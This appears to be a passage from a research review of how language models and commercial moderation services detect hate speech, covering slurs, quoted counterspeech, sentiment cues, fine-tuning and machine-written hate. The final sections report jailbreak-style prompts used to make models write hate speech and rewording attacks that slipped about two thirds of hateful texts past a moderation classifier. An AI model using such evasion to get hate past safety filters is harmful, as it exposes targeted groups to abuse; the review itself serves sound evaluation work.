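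These models therefore behave very differently from the BERT classifiers that Balkır and colleagues tested, most of which flagged at least 78% of harmless posts about Muslims. The prompted models rarely flag a sentence just because it names a group, but they may flag one just because it contains a slur.

Recognising a reclaimed slur often requires knowing who is speaking, which the post may not reveal. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, added signs of the speaker's identity to posts and found that models' classifications changed, more often for some ethnicities than for others, and less in larger models. An earlier version (2024) describes the signs as explicit and implicit, and interprets the changes as evidence that the models handle dialects poorly. Some changes could be correct, however, because the same slur can be an insult from an outsider and a greeting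 within the group.

### Quoting hate to condemn it

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges hate, and it often repeats the words it objects to. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the phrase, while someone who quotes it to say that the charge comes from medieval stereotypes only mentions it. A detector that relies on the phrase alone will flag both statements.

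In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on hateful statements paired with replies by human experts. They also asked the language models whether each text used hateful language or only mentioned it.

| Detector | Counterspeech flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
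| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| RoBERTa trained on hate speech | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 25.6% | 13.3% |

GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate. In a combined set of replies to hate and to misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that mistaking mention for use leads the model to wrongly flag replies. But both errors could instead occur because some replies are harder to understand.

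GPT-4 flagged counterspeech more often when it contained quotation marks. It flagged two of the seven replies to hate that had them (28.6%) and six of the 83 that did not (7.2%). This is surprising because quotation marks signal that the words belong to someone else, but with so few replies the difference is only suggestive.

GPT-4's errors also varied by group. It flagged 12.2% of counterspeech about Jews, 1.2% of counterspeech about women and none about disabled people. Unlike Wang and Song's templates, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the identity term from that of the rest of the reply, because the wording also differed between groups. MiniMax flagged 27 of 173 HateCheck cases that quote hate to challenge it, and its errors were spread evenly across the groups. Its explanations sometimes mentioned that the derogatory phrase was quoted but still gave the phrase as a reason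 for flagging the case.

Prompts can reduce this error. Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, an instruction that mentioning hateful language isn't necessarily hateful, several worked examples, and a request to reason step by step. False alarms on counterspeech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while detection of hateful statements fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The instruction without the examples or the step-by-step reasoning lowered false alarms to 5.4%. Both versions of the prompt addressed the specific confusion between use and mention, whereas the definition in Wang and Song's test only restated what hate speech is.

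### Varying sentiment while keeping the group

Testing whether a model relies on sentiment is harder, because turning hostility into praise usually also removes the hate. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compares seven systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, on more than 1.3 million sentences built from interchangeable parts. Each sentence names one of 125 groups, some by a slur, and makes a hostile, neutral or positive statement about it, such as "are a plague on society" or "are great people".

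On a scale from 0 to 1, positive sentences without slurs had average hate scores below .02 in most systems. Hostile sentences averaged between .51 and .94, depending on the system. Most of the systems therefore rated praise of a group as harmless, which the RoBERTa toxicity classifier studied by Nejadgholi and colleagues often failed to do. But this comparison can't show whether the systems respond to negative sentiment or to derogation, because the hostile sentences are both negative and demeaning.

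Sentences that praise people while calling them by a slur are more revealing, because they combine positive wording with an insult. For praise containing racial slurs, especially slurs against Black people, Claude's scores ranged from .855 to .998 and those of OpenAI's moderation service from .018 to .142. A slur was nearly enough for a high score from Claude, whatever the sentiment. In OpenAI's service, positive wording seems to have outweighed the slur, so the service would easily miss hate in friendly language.

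Mistral's service scored praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above .99, while OpenAI's scored it at .03 or below. The high scores suggest that the groups' names strongly affect the output of Mistral's service. These scores aren't clearly mistakes, because a policy might well prohibit praise for the Klan.

The systems' scores for hostile sentences differed too. For 98 of the 125 groups, their average scores had a standard deviation above .2. Some of this variation comes from different scales, since the language models gave ratings from 1 to 10 and the moderation services produced confidence scores. Prompt wording is a less likely explanation, because when Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, each language model's answers agreed almost perfectly across prompts. Each model seems to rate hate speech consistently, but differently from the others.

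Hostile sentences about sexual orientation, race and gender scored between .77 and .82 on average, compared with .56 for levels of education and .50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. This roughly fits a definition of hate speech based on protected groups, although the scores for unprotected groups are still high.

Fasching and Lelkes also varied aggression by adding calls for exclusion or violence to some of the sentences. They don't report how much these additions changed the scores. The Annenberg School for Communication, where both work, said in 2025 that the two were investigating the effect of incitement.

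Wang and Song provide some indirect evidence on whether models treat aggression as a sign of hate speech. All four of their models wrongly labelled the same 26 HateCheck cases, about ten times as many as chance would predict. In 24 of these, the text abused an individual or another unprotected target, as in "She should be killed." Strong hostility was evidently enough for a "hateful" label in these cases. The models may have been relying on aggression as a shortcut, or they may have been applying a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck's, as many people do. Nothing in the original prompt favoured HateCheck's definition.

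### Commercial moderation services

Many platforms buy moderation as a service instead of prompting a model themselves. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. They ran the tests in 2024, so the results may not describe the current versions.

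One test replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, such as a word for white people, and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. For most marginalised groups, the original sentence received a higher hate score than the altered one, especially when the sentence was harmless. The average difference was .24 for "gay" but .05 for the broader term "LGBTQ+", and terms for Latino people often scored lower than "white". The effect evidently depends on the particular word and its history. OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

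As in Wang and Song's audit, ordinary error rates could be misleading. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jews as toxic, although only 200 were. It also wrongly flagged many statements about Muslims, but swapping the identity terms showed no large bias against them. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" might have caused these errors.

They then estimated how much each word contributed to the services' errors. Identity terms such as "gay" and "jews" often led the services to flag harmless posts, while positive words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" contributed to missed hate speech. This fits the idea that the services use sentiment as a cue. However, the method replaced words with a mask, which creates unnatural text. It also examined only posts the services misclassified, and the same positive words may help them classify other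 posts correctly.

Two of the researchers also reviewed samples of the errors by hand. They attributed 19% to 28% of each service's misses to implicit hate and 4% to 9% to positive words. Another 8% to 15% referred to the target in an indirect or unusual way. Perspective had the most trouble with subtle statements. It missed 75% of the hateful ones in ToxiGen and flagged 1% of the harmless ones.

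### Unfamiliar datasets

A developer can also combine the two approaches and train a large language model on many hate speech datasets at once. This is instruction tuning, in which each training example is a written question with its correct answer. *From Specialization to Generalization* applies it to a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, using about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets. To test the model on unfamiliar data, the researchers retrain it several times, leaving out one dataset each time.

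The table gives macro-F1 on the main yes-or-no question in each of five datasets. The first two cover misogyny and sexism, HatEval19 covers hate against women and immigrants, and the other two include offensive language.

| Dataset | Qwen3, prompt only | Tuned without this dataset | Tuned with this dataset | GPT-5-mini, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18 | .598 | .784 | .810 | .709 |
| EDOS | .667 | .760 | .837 | .730 |
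| HASOC19 | .715 | .703 | .767 | .727 |
| HatEval19 | .581 | .525 | .568 | .668 |
| OffensEval20 | .808 | .888 | .928 | .897 |
| Average | .674 | .732 | .782 | .746 |

Tuning on other datasets raised the average by about six points, so some of what the model learned transfers. Adding training posts from the test dataset raised it by another five, but a developer can't count on that gain on a new platform. Without those posts, the tuned model did slightly worse on average than GPT-5-mini with only a prompt.

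HatEval19 is the most interesting exception. As Barbieri and colleagues noted, its test tweets differ from the rest in period and topic. After tuning on the dataset's training tweets, the model did slightly worse than it had without tuning, and ten points worse than GPT-5-mini. This could be because the model learned shortcuts from those tweets, or because it learned labelling habits from the other datasets that don't suit HatEval19.

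Tuning on English also lowered accuracy on hate speech in other languages. The tuned model did particularly badly on slurs, which differ between languages. A version tuned on only 1,000 examples from each dataset generally did better than the untuned model on the non-English versions of HateCheck.

### Machine-written hate

Language models can also write hate speech, which may differ from the human posts that most detectors were trained on. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2025 benchmark of such text with newer detectors. The next table shows F1 for the hateful class on the benchmark's original texts, along with the F1 of a program that flags every text, calculated from the share of hateful texts.

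| Model that wrote the text | Share hateful | Flagging everything | OpenAI's omni-Moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | .84 | .94 | .91 |
| Vicuna | 62% | .76 | .93 | .95 |
| GPT-4 | 30% | .46 | .66 | .75 |
| OPT | 27% | .43 | .61 | .58 |

Becker and colleagues conclude that detectors do worse on text from newer models such as GPT-4. But hate was also much rarer in GPT-4's text than in GPT-3.5's, which lowers F1 even if each hateful text is equally easy to recognise. The detectors scored even lower on a collection of human posts (.52 for omni-Moderation and .66 for TweetHate), so machine-written hate doesn't seem to be unusually hard to detect. The share of hateful posts may affect that comparison too.

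The researchers also generated new texts, but GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hate speech, even with prompts meant to bypass their safeguards. The new hateful texts therefore come from older or less restricted models. GPT-5-mini labelled most of the new texts, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. OpenAI's omni-Moderation scored best on these texts, perhaps because OpenAI also built the labelling model.

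The identity term "gay" can still cause false alarms. With the thresholds that Becker and colleagues chose, Perspective caught 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". The problem disappeared with the original benchmark's thresholds. A detector can thus score harmless texts about a group too high but flag them only when the threshold is low enough.

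Becker and colleagues also used software to reword hateful texts that the detectors had caught. Even the least effective method got about two thirds of a new sample past omni-Moderation. Still, omni-Moderation resisted most attacks somewhat better than the service it replaced. In a small sample checked by hand, most of the altered texts were still as hateful as the originals. Others no longer attacked the same group or were no longer hateful, so some of the apparent failures were correct decisions.
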